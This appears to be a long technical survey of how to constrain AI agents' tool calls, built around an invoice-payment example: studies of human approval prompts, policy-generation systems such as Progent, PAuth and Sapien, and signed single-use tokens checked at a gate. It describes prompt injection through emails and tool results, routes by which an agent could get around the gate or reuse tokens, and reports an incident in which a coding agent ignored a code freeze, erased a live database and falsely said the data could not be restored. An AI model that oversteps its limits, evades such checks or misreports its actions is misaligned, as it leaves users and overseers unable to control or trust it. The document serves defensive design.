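If people are bad at answering prompts, they could instead set the rules once, in a calm moment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

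The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or refused every action;
- 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven that overreached, after a model had let the other eight through;
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

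The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions, about 40% including those their rules blocked, compared with 59.6% for those who answered every prompt and 53.9% for those with the model. After statistical adjustment, the gap between writing rules and answering every prompt was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between writing rules and having the model was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

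The rules participants chose explain much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions at prompts during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. Reading private information was never part of the assigned tasks, so choosing "never" for it would not have interfered with them. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

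The rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% among the people who answered every prompt, but they saw only actions their rules had not already allowed or forbidden. Why they approved more is unclear. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that the matter was under control. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is evidently a poor indicator of protection.

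The study took about eleven minutes a person and involved no real money or messages. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The four categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the ride that the user ordered and the lounge pass that nobody asked for, so "ask" was a reasonable answer. A rule such as "pay suppliers on this list up to 1,000 euros" would have decided more cases in advance.

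### Are fewer, broader and better explained approvals safer?

Support differs considerably among the three parts of the claim that a few broad, well-explained approvals are safer than many small ones.

The evidence for asking for fewer approvals is mixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who answers five requests carefully with one who is clicking through the three-hundredth, so the stricter system, which asks more often, ends up with the worse outcome. That result comes from a model of fatigue that involved no human reviewers. In Yan's study, the people who answered all 18 prompts blocked the most, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue can't fully explain the misses, and reducing the number of prompts won't be enough to prevent them.

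There can also be too few checks. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, either with checks along the way or with one check at the end. The work took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time rather than harm. The case for intermediate checks is stronger for payments, since a single check after forty payments comes too late to stop any of them.

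Whether broader approvals are safer depends on where the wrong payments fall. Let *c* be the share of wrong payments, by value, that the user stops when asked about every one. Let *q* be the share that falls outside the limits of a bounded approval, and *d* the share of those that the user stops when the agent asks about them. Asking every time stops *c* of the money at risk. The bounded approval stops *qd*, because everything inside the limits goes through. It is therefore safer if

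*qd* > *c*.

If we use Anthropic's figures purely as an illustration, *c* is 13.6% and *d* is 17% because there are few prompts. Then *q* has to exceed 80%, so more than four-fifths of the money in wrong payments must fall outside the limits. If the gate refuses payments outside the limits instead of asking, *d* is 100% and *q* only has to exceed 13.6%. The 20,000-euro ceiling, which the formula leaves out, also helps the bounded approval. So the broader approval is safer if its limits catch the likely errors and a refusal there is final. With the session-wide approval (c), nothing falls outside the limits, so *q* is zero and the approval is never safer on this measure.

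Better explanation has the most direct support. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe, on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth screen used the same facts but stated their combined effect in one sentence, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and participants approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

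Most of the gain came from showing the facts at all. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, and its interval included zero. The researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. Even on the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Explanation also takes time. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fourth screen. At those rates, approving forty invoices one by one would take about 11 minutes with the conventional prompt and 22 with the fourth screen. Few users will spend 22 minutes on this every week, so good explanations work best when there are few prompts.

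But an agent can limit the number of prompts without asking for broad approvals. It could show all forty invoices in one list, with the amount, account and matching order for each, and flag the ones that look unusual. One approval would then cover those forty exact payments, totalling 18,400 euros, and nothing else. The list would resemble the plans that users do scrutinize, although none of these studies tested one. This works only when the agent knows the payments in advance. For invoices that arrive during the month, the closest alternative is to approve a bounded class of payments.

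### Should irreversible acts always need an exact approval?

The usual advice is to save exact approvals for irreversible actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run without a prompt. For the middle tier, the user gets a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft likewise argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

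People seem to look harder when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Among Yan's participants who answered every prompt, 88.2% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 20.6% let it announce their trip publicly. Yet 35.3% let it permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Anthropic's testers did far worse with plainly destructive commands. They were busy with other work and had to read code, while Yan's participants read plain sentences and had nothing else to do.

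An exact approval is worth having for an irreversible action, but it shouldn't be the only protection. A maximum amount, a fixed list of accounts or a second person's approval still works when the first person approves a request without reading it.

The advice also fails when irreversible acts are frequent. A bank transfer is hard to get back once it has arrived, so each of the forty payments would need its own prompt, as in arrangement (a). How much one approval covers must therefore also depend on the value and frequency of the acts. Sometimes a builder can instead make an act reversible for a few hours. If the payment service holds transfers until the evening, the user can cancel one that afternoon.

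In the table below, an action counts as reversible only if its consequences can be undone. Changing Halden's bank details back takes a minute, but that doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong account. High value means anything the company would not accept losing to a single mistake, including confidential information.

| Can it be undone? | Value | How often | What one approval should cover | Example |
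|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Often | A standing rule for named targets | Look up the status of a payment |
| Yes | Low | Rarely | One session | Edit a draft summary of the invoices |
| Yes | High | Often | One task, with a plan and time to cancel | Schedule large payments for the evening |
| Yes | High | Rarely | One exact call | Reorganize the ledger from a backup copy |
| No | Low | Often | A bounded class with ceilings, or a list of exact calls | Pay listed suppliers up to 1,000 euros each |
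| No | Low | Rarely | One exact call | Pay invoice 4471 |
| No | High | Often | One exact call each, within a fixed maximum | Pay invoices above 1,000 euros |
| No | High | Rarely | One exact call, with its consequences stated and a second person's approval | Change Halden's bank details, or email out the ledger |

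## Turning a request in words into exact limits

A person says, "Pay the Halden invoice." To check the payment, the gate needs the tool, the invoice number, the amount, the account to debit, the account to credit and the number of payments allowed. The sentence gives the tool and the supplier, and the word "the" implies a single payment. The other values come from the ledger, the supplier record and the company's settings.

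Somebody or something has to write that translation, and the gate enforces whatever it receives. If the translation contains 4472 where the user meant 4471, the gate lets the wrong payment through and blocks the right one. Four authors could write the limits:

| Author of the limits | When | A likely limit for "Pay the Halden invoice" | Does invoice 4472 get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator | Before any task | Listed suppliers, up to 1,000 euros a payment | Yes |
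| The user, through rules | Before the task, or when a prompt appears | "Allow payments to Halden" | Yes |
| A model that writes a policy for each task | When the user makes the request | One payment to Halden, for an amount on the invoice list | Yes, unless the policy fixes the number |
| A procedure that derives the permitted calls from the task text | When the user makes the request | One transfer, computed from the ledger's entry for 4471 | No, if the text identifies 4471 |

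### Limits that an administrator or the user writes

An administrator's policy needs no model, so it still holds when a model fails. But the administrator can't know what the user will ask for. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that caps payments at 500 dollars. If the user tells the agent to pay 100 dollars, the policy would still let it pay 499.

The difficulty grows with the range of work an agent does. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that sending money is right when the user wants to refund a friend but theft when the user asked for an inbox summary. A fixed policy has to allow the payment in both cases or forbid it in both.

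Users know what they want, but the people who wrote rules in Yan's study stopped fewer overreaching actions than those who answered every prompt. Software can make the user's job easier by working out which permissions a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, published such a system in December 2025. It works in four steps:

1. MiniScope groups a service's tools by their OAuth scopes. A group that covers more tools than another counts as broader and more sensitive.
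2. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. It uses integer linear programming, a method for choosing among yes-or-no options at the lowest total cost.
4. The user approves any permission not yet granted, and MiniScope then checks each call against the granted set.

Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions for each request. Commercial models found the smallest set of permissions in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. The requests were synthetic, but the permissions were real ones from ten applications, including Gmail and Slack. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

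A task may have more than one "smallest" set of permissions, since two sets may each suffice although neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. The solver also minimizes permissions for the agent's plan, so if the plan contains a call nobody wanted, only the user can block it, by refusing to confirm. MiniScope gives no protection within a scope. Once the user has granted payments, the agent can pay invoice 4472 or change the amount.

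### Progent: a model writes the policy

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, first posted in April 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The first policy is often incomplete, because the agent learns things as it works. After a tool call, the model may therefore propose a new policy. This is risky, since the result it has just read could contain an attacker's instructions. A solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical conditions implies another, compares the two policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that the old policy *P* allows, and *A(P′)* the set under the proposal. If

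*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

the proposal allows nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it counts as an expansion and needs approval. For example, a policy that allows a payment for any Halden invoice may shrink to one that allows 840 euros for 4471. Replacing 4471 with 4472 would leave the policy just as narrow, but it would allow a new call, so it needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent, even with every expansion approved automatically. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person reviewing them would see few prompts.

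*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hand-written policies are error-prone and that Progent's updates may loosen the limits when tool results are malicious. The solver detects when an update does this, but somebody still has to reject the update.

### PAuth: servers derive the permitted calls

Sharma and colleagues distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, which also includes the operands, as in "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". OAuth scopes specify only operators, so a scope for payments permits any payment, including one for invoice 4472.

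They argue that finer scopes can't close this gap. Every combination of amount, recipient and date would need its own scope, and nobody can write one in advance for a value that doesn't exist yet, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance". Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for specific transactions, can carry an exact amount, but only once someone knows it, so the user would have to confirm each call as it came up. This argument is weaker for a single payment whose details the user already knows, and matters most when one service's response determines the next service's call.

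Their alternative, PAuth (March 2026), treats a submitted task as approval for exactly the calls needed to carry it out. The user signs the task text, so the agent cannot alter it, and each service involved receives a copy. Each service then prepares its own rules:

1. A language model at the service translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees only the task and the tool descriptions. If the program still breaks the grammar after two retries, the service authorizes nothing.
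2. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine each call to that service, namely the source of every operand and the conditions that must hold. The result is a natural-language slice. The name comes from program slicing, a technique for finding the statements that affect one variable.
3. Ordinary code turns the slice into rules. Nobody runs the program itself.

Suppose the company's ledger and its bank both use PAuth, and the user signs this task: "If invoice 4471 from Halden Paper is unpaid, pay it from the business account to the account on file." The bank's slice might look like this, where "let" names a value and "assert" sets a condition:

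```
let inv = ledger.get_invoice("4471")
let sup = ledger.get_supplier("Halden Paper")
assert inv.supplier == sup.id
assert inv.status == "unpaid"
bank.transfer("Business account", sup.account, inv.amount)
```

The agent fetches the invoice and the supplier record. The ledger returns each in a signed envelope containing the value and the expression that produced it. The agent attaches the envelopes to its transfer request. The bank verifies the ledger's signatures and checks both conditions. It then computes the account and the amount from the signed records and compares them with the request. If the agent requested 840 euros to the account on file, the bank sends the payment without a prompt.

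If the agent asks for 8,400 euros, or uses the account number from the email, the values differ and the bank asks the user about that exact transfer. Paying 4472 also fails, because the slice refers to 4471. If the mail service also uses PAuth, it would find no email in the task and would ask before sending the ledger.

It is less clear whether the agent could repeat the payment. Sharma and colleagues intend permission to end when the task is done, but the matching step they describe compares values and does not count calls. After the time-out, the agent still has the envelope that shows 4471 as unpaid, so the bank would also have to record that it has already paid 4471.

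AuthBench, the benchmark built to test PAuth, has 100 tasks, made up of AgentDojo's tasks and five new shopping tasks. Tasks that left out details also have a complete version. For example, "add her to the necessary channels" became an instruction that named two channels. The benchmark also includes 634 wrong calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task does not need, or skip a condition.

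With the complete wording, all 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. With the original wording, 71 did, and the other 29 led to a question because a value was missing or only available in a file. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls under both wordings by asking the user about them. The result was the same on a second platform, where the tools ran as separate servers.

The score of 100 depends on task descriptions that researchers had carefully completed, so 71 is probably closer to what ordinary users would see. The wrong calls also came from changing correct ones, so they don't test whether the servers understood a vague request. Deployment is demanding too, because every service has to run a language model and read the whole task, including the parts that concern other services. A company can instead run a trusted proxy that performs the checks for services that lack PAuth.

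### Values that become known during the task

If the user doesn't know the amount when approving a payment, the approval can name its source instead, such as "the amount in the ledger's entry for 4471". Sapien, published in October 2026, generates policies of this kind. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its policy makes the agent read the invoice list before paying, allows payment only to Acme, and checks the amount against the list.

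Such a check is only as reliable as the source of the data. Sharma and colleagues assume that a service accurately reports data for which it is the authority, as Citi is for a Citi balance. In the Halden case, the authority for the account number should be the supplier record rather than a PDF invoice, because whoever sent the invoice chose the numbers in it. When a model has to extract a value from a file, PAuth treats the value as unpredictable, and the service asks the user. To avoid that interruption, the agent can look up the value beforehand and highlight it in the task text for the user to confirm and sign.

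For the Halden payment, the rules could be these:

| Value | Who or what may supply it | When the agent must ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | The user, or the ledger if only one Halden invoice is unpaid | More than one invoice fits |
| Amount | The ledger's entry, matched to an order | Only the PDF gives the amount, or it exceeds the user's ceiling |
| Halden's account | The supplier record | The record has changed since the approval |
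| Account to debit | A company setting | The setting is missing or names several accounts |
| Whether 4471 is unpaid | The ledger and the bank's payment status | The status is still unknown after a lookup |

Sometimes the steps themselves are unknown, as when a user says, "Do the tasks on my TODO list." Sapien leaves a hole in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list, treating the list as part of the user's request. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the list. If the user says, "Do what Halden's email asks," the same mechanism lets the email's sender write the policy. Under Progent, any new permission that results from reading the email counts as an expansion and goes to whoever approves expansions.

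A checker also needs a way to handle doubtful cases. In *MasDrift* (2026), the checker can return "match", "uncertain" or "mismatch", and if the checking model fails, the result counts as "uncertain", not as permission. *ClawGuard* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rules to refer a type of action to the user when the task may not need it.

When an action is refused, PAuth asks the user, while Sapien returns the refusal to the agent with the reason, so that the agent can correct itself. On long tasks in realistic office software, Sapien's agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by an allowed one, because most blocks stopped the change the user wanted, and there was no other way to make it. This suggests sending a refused lookup back to the agent and a refused payment to the user.

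### Does the translator just make the agent's mistakes?

In both PAuth and Progent, a model still interprets the user's request, so a critic could object that the model deriving the limits may misread it just as the agent might. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to model-written policies in general, because nothing guarantees that a model will apply an instruction such as "use least privilege" correctly or consistently.

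One reply is that the agent reads emails and web pages from strangers, while the translator in Sapien or PAuth initially sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. An attacker's email therefore can't reach the translator. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents and sets a ceiling for the whole task before any text from the repository is available. But users sometimes paste a stranger's text into a request, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may lead PAuth to derive a broader slice than the user intended.

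The translator's work is also easier to check, because it produces a short set of limits that a person or a program can examine before anything happens. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only proposes policies, and a solver searches them for gaps and conflicts. But a solver can't tell which invoice the user meant. *Environment Steering* (2026) relied on checking its generated policies by hand, and acknowledges that some may still be too strict, irrelevant, too permissive or missing.

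Sharma and colleagues add that most translation errors are harmless, because PAuth blocks every call that no rule permits. To cause harm, a wrong rule would have to match a wrong call by coincidence, which is unlikely given the number of possible accounts and amounts. One of their own slices shows how an error can fail safely. A tenant who has just moved wants the standing rent order to pay the new landlord, but the slice searches for an order that already pays the new landlord. If the order still pays the old one, the search finds nothing and the bank asks the user. Two of the researchers had inspected all 100 sets of slices and judged them faithful.

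An agent and a translator can easily make the same mistake, so the argument from coincidence works only for random errors. If two Halden invoices are unpaid, the translator may write "the first unpaid Halden invoice" and the agent may also take the first on the list. The gate then approves the payment even if the user meant the other invoice. PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous and leaves this problem to a separate confirmation step. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Sapien, which permits a reply to either Bob if the user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox holds messages from two Bobs. A partial remedy is to require that exactly one record match the description. PAuth's restricted Python can filter a list and count the results, so a slice could include that condition.

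Sapien's evaluation gives some idea of how tight generated policies are. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy would allow any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the model that wrote them, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report, which exact rules can't judge. On Toolathlon, 16% of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy was looser than it needed to be. One AgentDojo policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could edit but left the new recipient open, an error that would redirect Halden's money.

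Some policies were also too strict. One required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy.

Derived limits protect well against an agent that strays from the request or obeys a stranger, but much less against a request that both the agent and the model writing the limits misunderstand. Combining limits from several sources reduces the damage. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows it for the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Progent lets an organization, a developer and a user add fixed rules, and a generated policy cannot permit what those rules forbid.

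For the unpaid invoices, an administrator could set the supplier list and the limit of 1,000 euros, a translator could derive the single payment, and the user could confirm one line: "840 euros for invoice 4471, to Halden's account on file." If the translator picked invoice 4472 by mistake, the user could see the wrong number on that line. If the user missed it, the administrator's limit would still cap the loss.

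## Issuing a token for one action and checking it at the call

Once the user has confirmed the line "840 euros for invoice 4471, to Halden's account on file", the issuer has to turn it into a record that the gate can check without asking anyone what it meant. With invented names and numbers, the record could look like this:

```
{
  "id":        "pay-7c1e90",
  "user":      "m.lindqvist",
  "agent":     "invoice-agent",
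  "session":   "run-0412",
  "tool":      "pay_invoice",
  "target":    "invoice 4471",
  "arguments": {
    "amount_cents": 84000,
    "currency":     "EUR",
    "from_account": "business-1",
    "to_account":   "DE00111122223333444455"
  },
  "purpose":   "settle_invoice",
  "expires":   "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
  "uses":      1
}
```

The issuer signs this record and would normally add its own name, the name of the gate that may accept the token and, for holder binding, the holder's public key.

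Leaving out a field lets at least one adjacent action through:

| Field left out | What can get through |
|---|---|
| User | A colleague who may not approve payments starts a task, and the agent pays 4471 on the first user's approval |
| Agent | The subagent with the remaining invoices finds the token in its instructions and makes the payment itself |
| Session | A later task that was only meant to produce a report picks up the unused token and pays 4471 |
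| Tool | The agent edits invoice 4471, for example to put new bank details on it, instead of paying it |
| Target | The agent pays invoice 4472, if that also comes to 840 euros |
| Arguments | The agent pays 8,400 euros, or pays into the account from the email |
| Purpose | Under an approval for a class of payments, the agent sends Halden a deposit for a new order |
| Expiry | The agent pays next month, after the office has settled the invoice by hand |
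| Number of uses | The agent pays 4471 again after the time-out |
| Identifier | The agent pays 4471 again, because the gate can't tell whether it has seen this token before |

Purpose is the least useful field. When a token covers one exact payment, the other fields already specify what is allowed. The model also usually supplies the purpose, and a model that has misread the task can write "settle_invoice" next to any payment. *AgentCap*, whose tokens include a declared intent, treats that field as a limit on reuse, not as evidence of the agent's good intentions.

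According to the list of changes in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, so the harness has to create the token's session value. A server can issue a handle to connect several calls, but the handle is a poor choice for the session field because it is passed as an ordinary tool argument, which the model could copy into another session. The gate also cannot recognize a repeated payment by its request number, because if the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new number.

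The ten fields describe the action but not the circumstances in which the user approved it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent systems, adds preconditions to the record. In its example, an agent may publish a makeup quiz only if nobody has attempted it and it isn't already public. For the payment, the preconditions could be that 4471 is unpaid and Halden's supplier record hasn't changed since the approval.

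### Putting the arguments in one standard form

The token can contain the arguments or only a hash of them. A hash is shorter and keeps account numbers out of logs, although someone who knows the other values can try amounts until the hash matches. Its main drawback is that the gate can use it only to check whether two sets of arguments are identical, not whether a payment is within a limit of 1,000 euros. An approval for a class of payments therefore has to state its limits in plain form.

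Even for one exact payment, the hash is useful only if everybody writes the payment in the same way. These two calls request the same thing:

```
{"invoice": "4471", "amount": 840, "to": "DE00 1111 2222 3333 4444 55"}
{"to": "DE00111122223333444455", "amount": 840.00, "invoice": "4471"}
```

Their hashes differ because the order of the fields, the extra zeros and the spaces all affect the hash. If the user approves the first and the agent sends the second, the gate refuses a payment that the user wanted. The user then gets another prompt for the same invoice, which trains them to click without reading.

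The opposite error is worse. Consider this call:

```
{"invoice": "4471", "amount": 840, "to": "Halden"}
```

"Halden" is an alias, and the payment service looks up the account behind it when the call arrives. If someone changes the supplier record between the approval and the payment, the money goes to a different account, but the text and its hash stay the same. Defaults carry the same risk because the call specifies neither a currency nor an account to debit, so a change in the company's settings can change the payment without changing the hash. Tidying the text too much can also make different payments look alike. For example, stripping leading zeros turns invoice 04471 into invoice 4471.

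A safe order of work is:

1. Refuse a call with unknown, repeated or missing fields.
2. Fill in every default, so that the currency and the account to debit appear in the record.
3. Replace every alias with what it currently stands for, such as Halden's account number.
4. Write each type of value in one way only, such as amounts in whole cents and account numbers without spaces.
5. Sort the fields by name, encode the text in one agreed way, and compute the hash.

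The tool must then run on this standard form. If the gate hashes the standard form but forwards the agent's original text, the payment service may parse that text differently from the gate. For instance, if "amount" appears twice, one program may take the first value and the other the last.

Existing standards mostly avoid the problem by comparing strictly or by covering less of the request. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, forbids any normalization when a server compares two strings, so "840" and "840.00" count as different. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues), a standard for holder binding, requires the client to sign only a small part of each web request, because normalizing the whole message is so difficult. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that software accept capital letters in a server's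 address, but forbids clients from adjusting an issuer's name in any way before comparing it.

Strict comparison is the safer default for payments because it usually errs by blocking a valid call. But it doesn't help when the meaning of an alias or default has changed and the text has stayed the same.

### From the proposal to the payment

With the fields and the standard form settled, the payment of invoice 4471 goes through seven steps:

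1. Propose. The model writes a tool call for the payment. The harness passes it to the issuer.
2. Evaluate policy. The issuer puts the arguments in standard form and checks them against the company's rules. Halden must be a listed supplier, for instance, and 4471 must exist and be unpaid.
3. Obtain approval. The issuer shows the user the payment, in words that it has generated from the standard form. It can skip this step if the payment falls within limits that the user has already approved.
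4. Sign. The issuer creates the token and signs it.
5. Present. The harness attaches the token to the call and sends both to the gate. With holder binding, it also proves that it has the private key.
6. Verify. The gate checks the signature, the expiry, the agent, the session and whether anyone has used or withdrawn the token. It puts the arguments of the actual call in standard form, compares them with the token, and checks the preconditions again.
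7. Run. The gate marks the token as used, adds the payment credential and calls the payment service. It then stores a receipt with the bank's reference number.

Steps 2 and 3 involve separate checks, and a call can pass some and fail others. The UT Austin slides distinguish four: the program must be able to read the request, the things it names must exist, the agent must have the right to ask for it, and a person must have accepted exactly this effect. A payment for 4471 can be well formed and refer to a real invoice even if the agent has no right to make payments, or has that right but not the user's approval.

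In the slides' sample code, the approval contains a hash of the prepared action, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry 15 minutes later and a single-use random number. If the user approved the payment at 2:00 p.m. and someone changed the supplier record at 2:05, the program would stop and prepare a new proposal rather than adjust the old one. The absence of a person doesn't count as permission either, which matters for agents that run unattended at night.

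Some designs leave out human approval. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Scoped Agent Capability Token* describes open-source software, still in preview, in which a policy engine decides whether to allow each tool call. For each call it allows, it creates a token for a specific tool, action, resource and time window. The tool's endpoint verifies the token before running, and the software records the decision. This suits routine calls, but the token proves only that the policy allowed the call, not that a user wanted it.

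### Keeping the key and the confirmation away from the agent

An agent that can read the signing key can sign its own token for invoice 4472, and the gate would accept it because the signature is valid. So the issuer has to run somewhere the agent's commands can't reach, and a separate program on the same machine isn't enough.

Fett and colleagues point out that if the key is locked in special hardware, an attacker whose code runs inside the client can't copy it but can still have it sign things while the client is online. An issuer that signs whatever it receives would have the same weakness, so the issuer must sign only records it has built itself, after its own policy check and the user's answer.

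The confirmation step needs the same protection. If the agent controls the user's browser, it may be able to click "approve". If it writes the text of the prompt, it can show 840 euros while submitting 8,400 for signature. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses a similar risk by requiring payment providers to protect the amount, the payee and everything the payer sees while approving. On a multi-purpose device such as a phone, they must also use separate secure environments and guard against altered software. A small company could send the confirmation to the user's phone, provided the agent has no access to the phone or its messages.

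The gate belongs directly in front of the payment service, and it works only if every route to the service passes through it. The UT Austin slides describe a failure in July 2025, when the company SaaStr was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent ran a command that erased records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies from the live database. The user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, but the freeze existed only as words in the conversation, and one credential opened both the development and the live database. The agent also claimed falsely that nobody could restore the data, so the receipt in step 7 should come from the bank, not from the agent.

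A gate in front of a tool named "pay_invoice" is of little use if the agent can also reach the bank in another way. The possible routes include:

- a shell command that calls the bank's programming interface;
- a browser that is still logged in to the bank's website;
- a script that the agent writes now and a scheduler runs at night;
- a local tool server that has its own bank login.

For servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the harness, the Model Context Protocol recommends taking credentials from environment settings, which other programs on the machine may be able to read. UT Austin also notes that when a script calls a service from its own code, the harness's permission rules don't apply, because the call is not a tool call. The most reliable arrangement is for only the gate to hold the payment credential and for the bank to accept payments only from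 the gate.

The issuer and the gate can share a machine, but separating them is worthwhile when tokens are signed. The gate then needs only the public key to check tokens, so an attacker who breaks into it can't create tokens for other gates. The attacker could still misuse the payment credential stored on the gate.

### AgentCap's thirteen parts and seven conditions

*AgentCap*, by two researchers at Virginia Tech, is one of the most fully specified systems of this kind. It has four main components. A wrapper around the agent's tools requests a token for each call, a policy engine decides and signs, a gateway checks the token, and the tool server does the work. The token has thirteen parts, shown here with the values that its sample banking policy would give for invoice 4471:

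| Parts of the token | Values for the payment |
|---|---|
| Agent, session | The invoice agent, in its current session |
| Action, resource, declared intent | Write; the bank account's transfers; pay a bill |
| Time of issue, expiry, number of calls | Valid for 30 seconds, for one call |
| Trust score at issue, prerequisites, groups for forbidden combinations | At least 0.8; reading the balance; financial writes |
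| Token identifier, reference to the log entry | Created for each token |

There is no field for the user. The policy engine issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not put the agent in a sandbox, as it does after repeated anomalies.
2. The requested tool is in the catalog.
3. Protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
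5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token for every prerequisite, from the same session.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with permissions the agent already holds in that session.

A token alone cannot enforce the third condition, argument provenance. Whoever writes the policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and selected fields of the company's own database, and others as untrusted, such as the text of emails. During the task, AgentCap records which values each source provided. If Halden's new account number appears only in an email, the agent gets no token for a payment to it. If the number is also in the supplier record, the payment can go ahead, so the check fails when an employee has copied a fraudulent number into that record.

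The sample policy protects only the recipient. The amount could come from a stranger's email, and the provenance check would not cover it. In the researchers' own tests, some of the successful attacks used arguments that the policy had left unprotected.

The prerequisite also doesn't show that the account contains enough money for a payment. The agent must hold a token for reading the balance, which shows only that it had permission to look.

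The trust score can make payments hard to get after one mistake. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, exactly the threshold for payments in the sample policy. Each anomaly, including a refused request, multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. One refusal at the start lowers the score to 0.56. The distance to 1 is then 0.44, and it has to shrink to 0.20, so the agent needs the smallest *n* for which

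0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20.

That is 79 normal outcomes in a row. For a company with forty invoices, one misread account number could hold up the whole queue, so a builder might prefer to have a person handle the next payment.

A policy can forbid a combination of permissions by putting reading the ledger in one group and sending mail outside the company in another, and prohibiting the agent from holding both. *AgentCap* describes this as a rule about permissions held at the same time. If an expired token no longer counts as held, the agent could read the ledger, wait 30 seconds for that token to expire, and ask for the mail token with the ledger still in its context. It would be safer to record what the session has read and keep the prohibition until the session ends.

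### What depends on AgentCap's wrapper

None of the token's thirteen parts contains the call's arguments or a hash of them, although the policy engine receives the payee and amount when it decides. *AgentCap* lists the gateway's subsequent checks as the signature, expiry, revocation, remaining calls, the agent's identity, the action and the resource. For 30 seconds, the token is therefore valid for any single transfer from the account, whatever the payee or amount.

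Preventing a swap is up to the wrapper, which has to do three things correctly:

- submit to the policy engine exactly the arguments that it will later send to the tool;
- attach the token to that call and no other;
- keep the token out of the model's reach.

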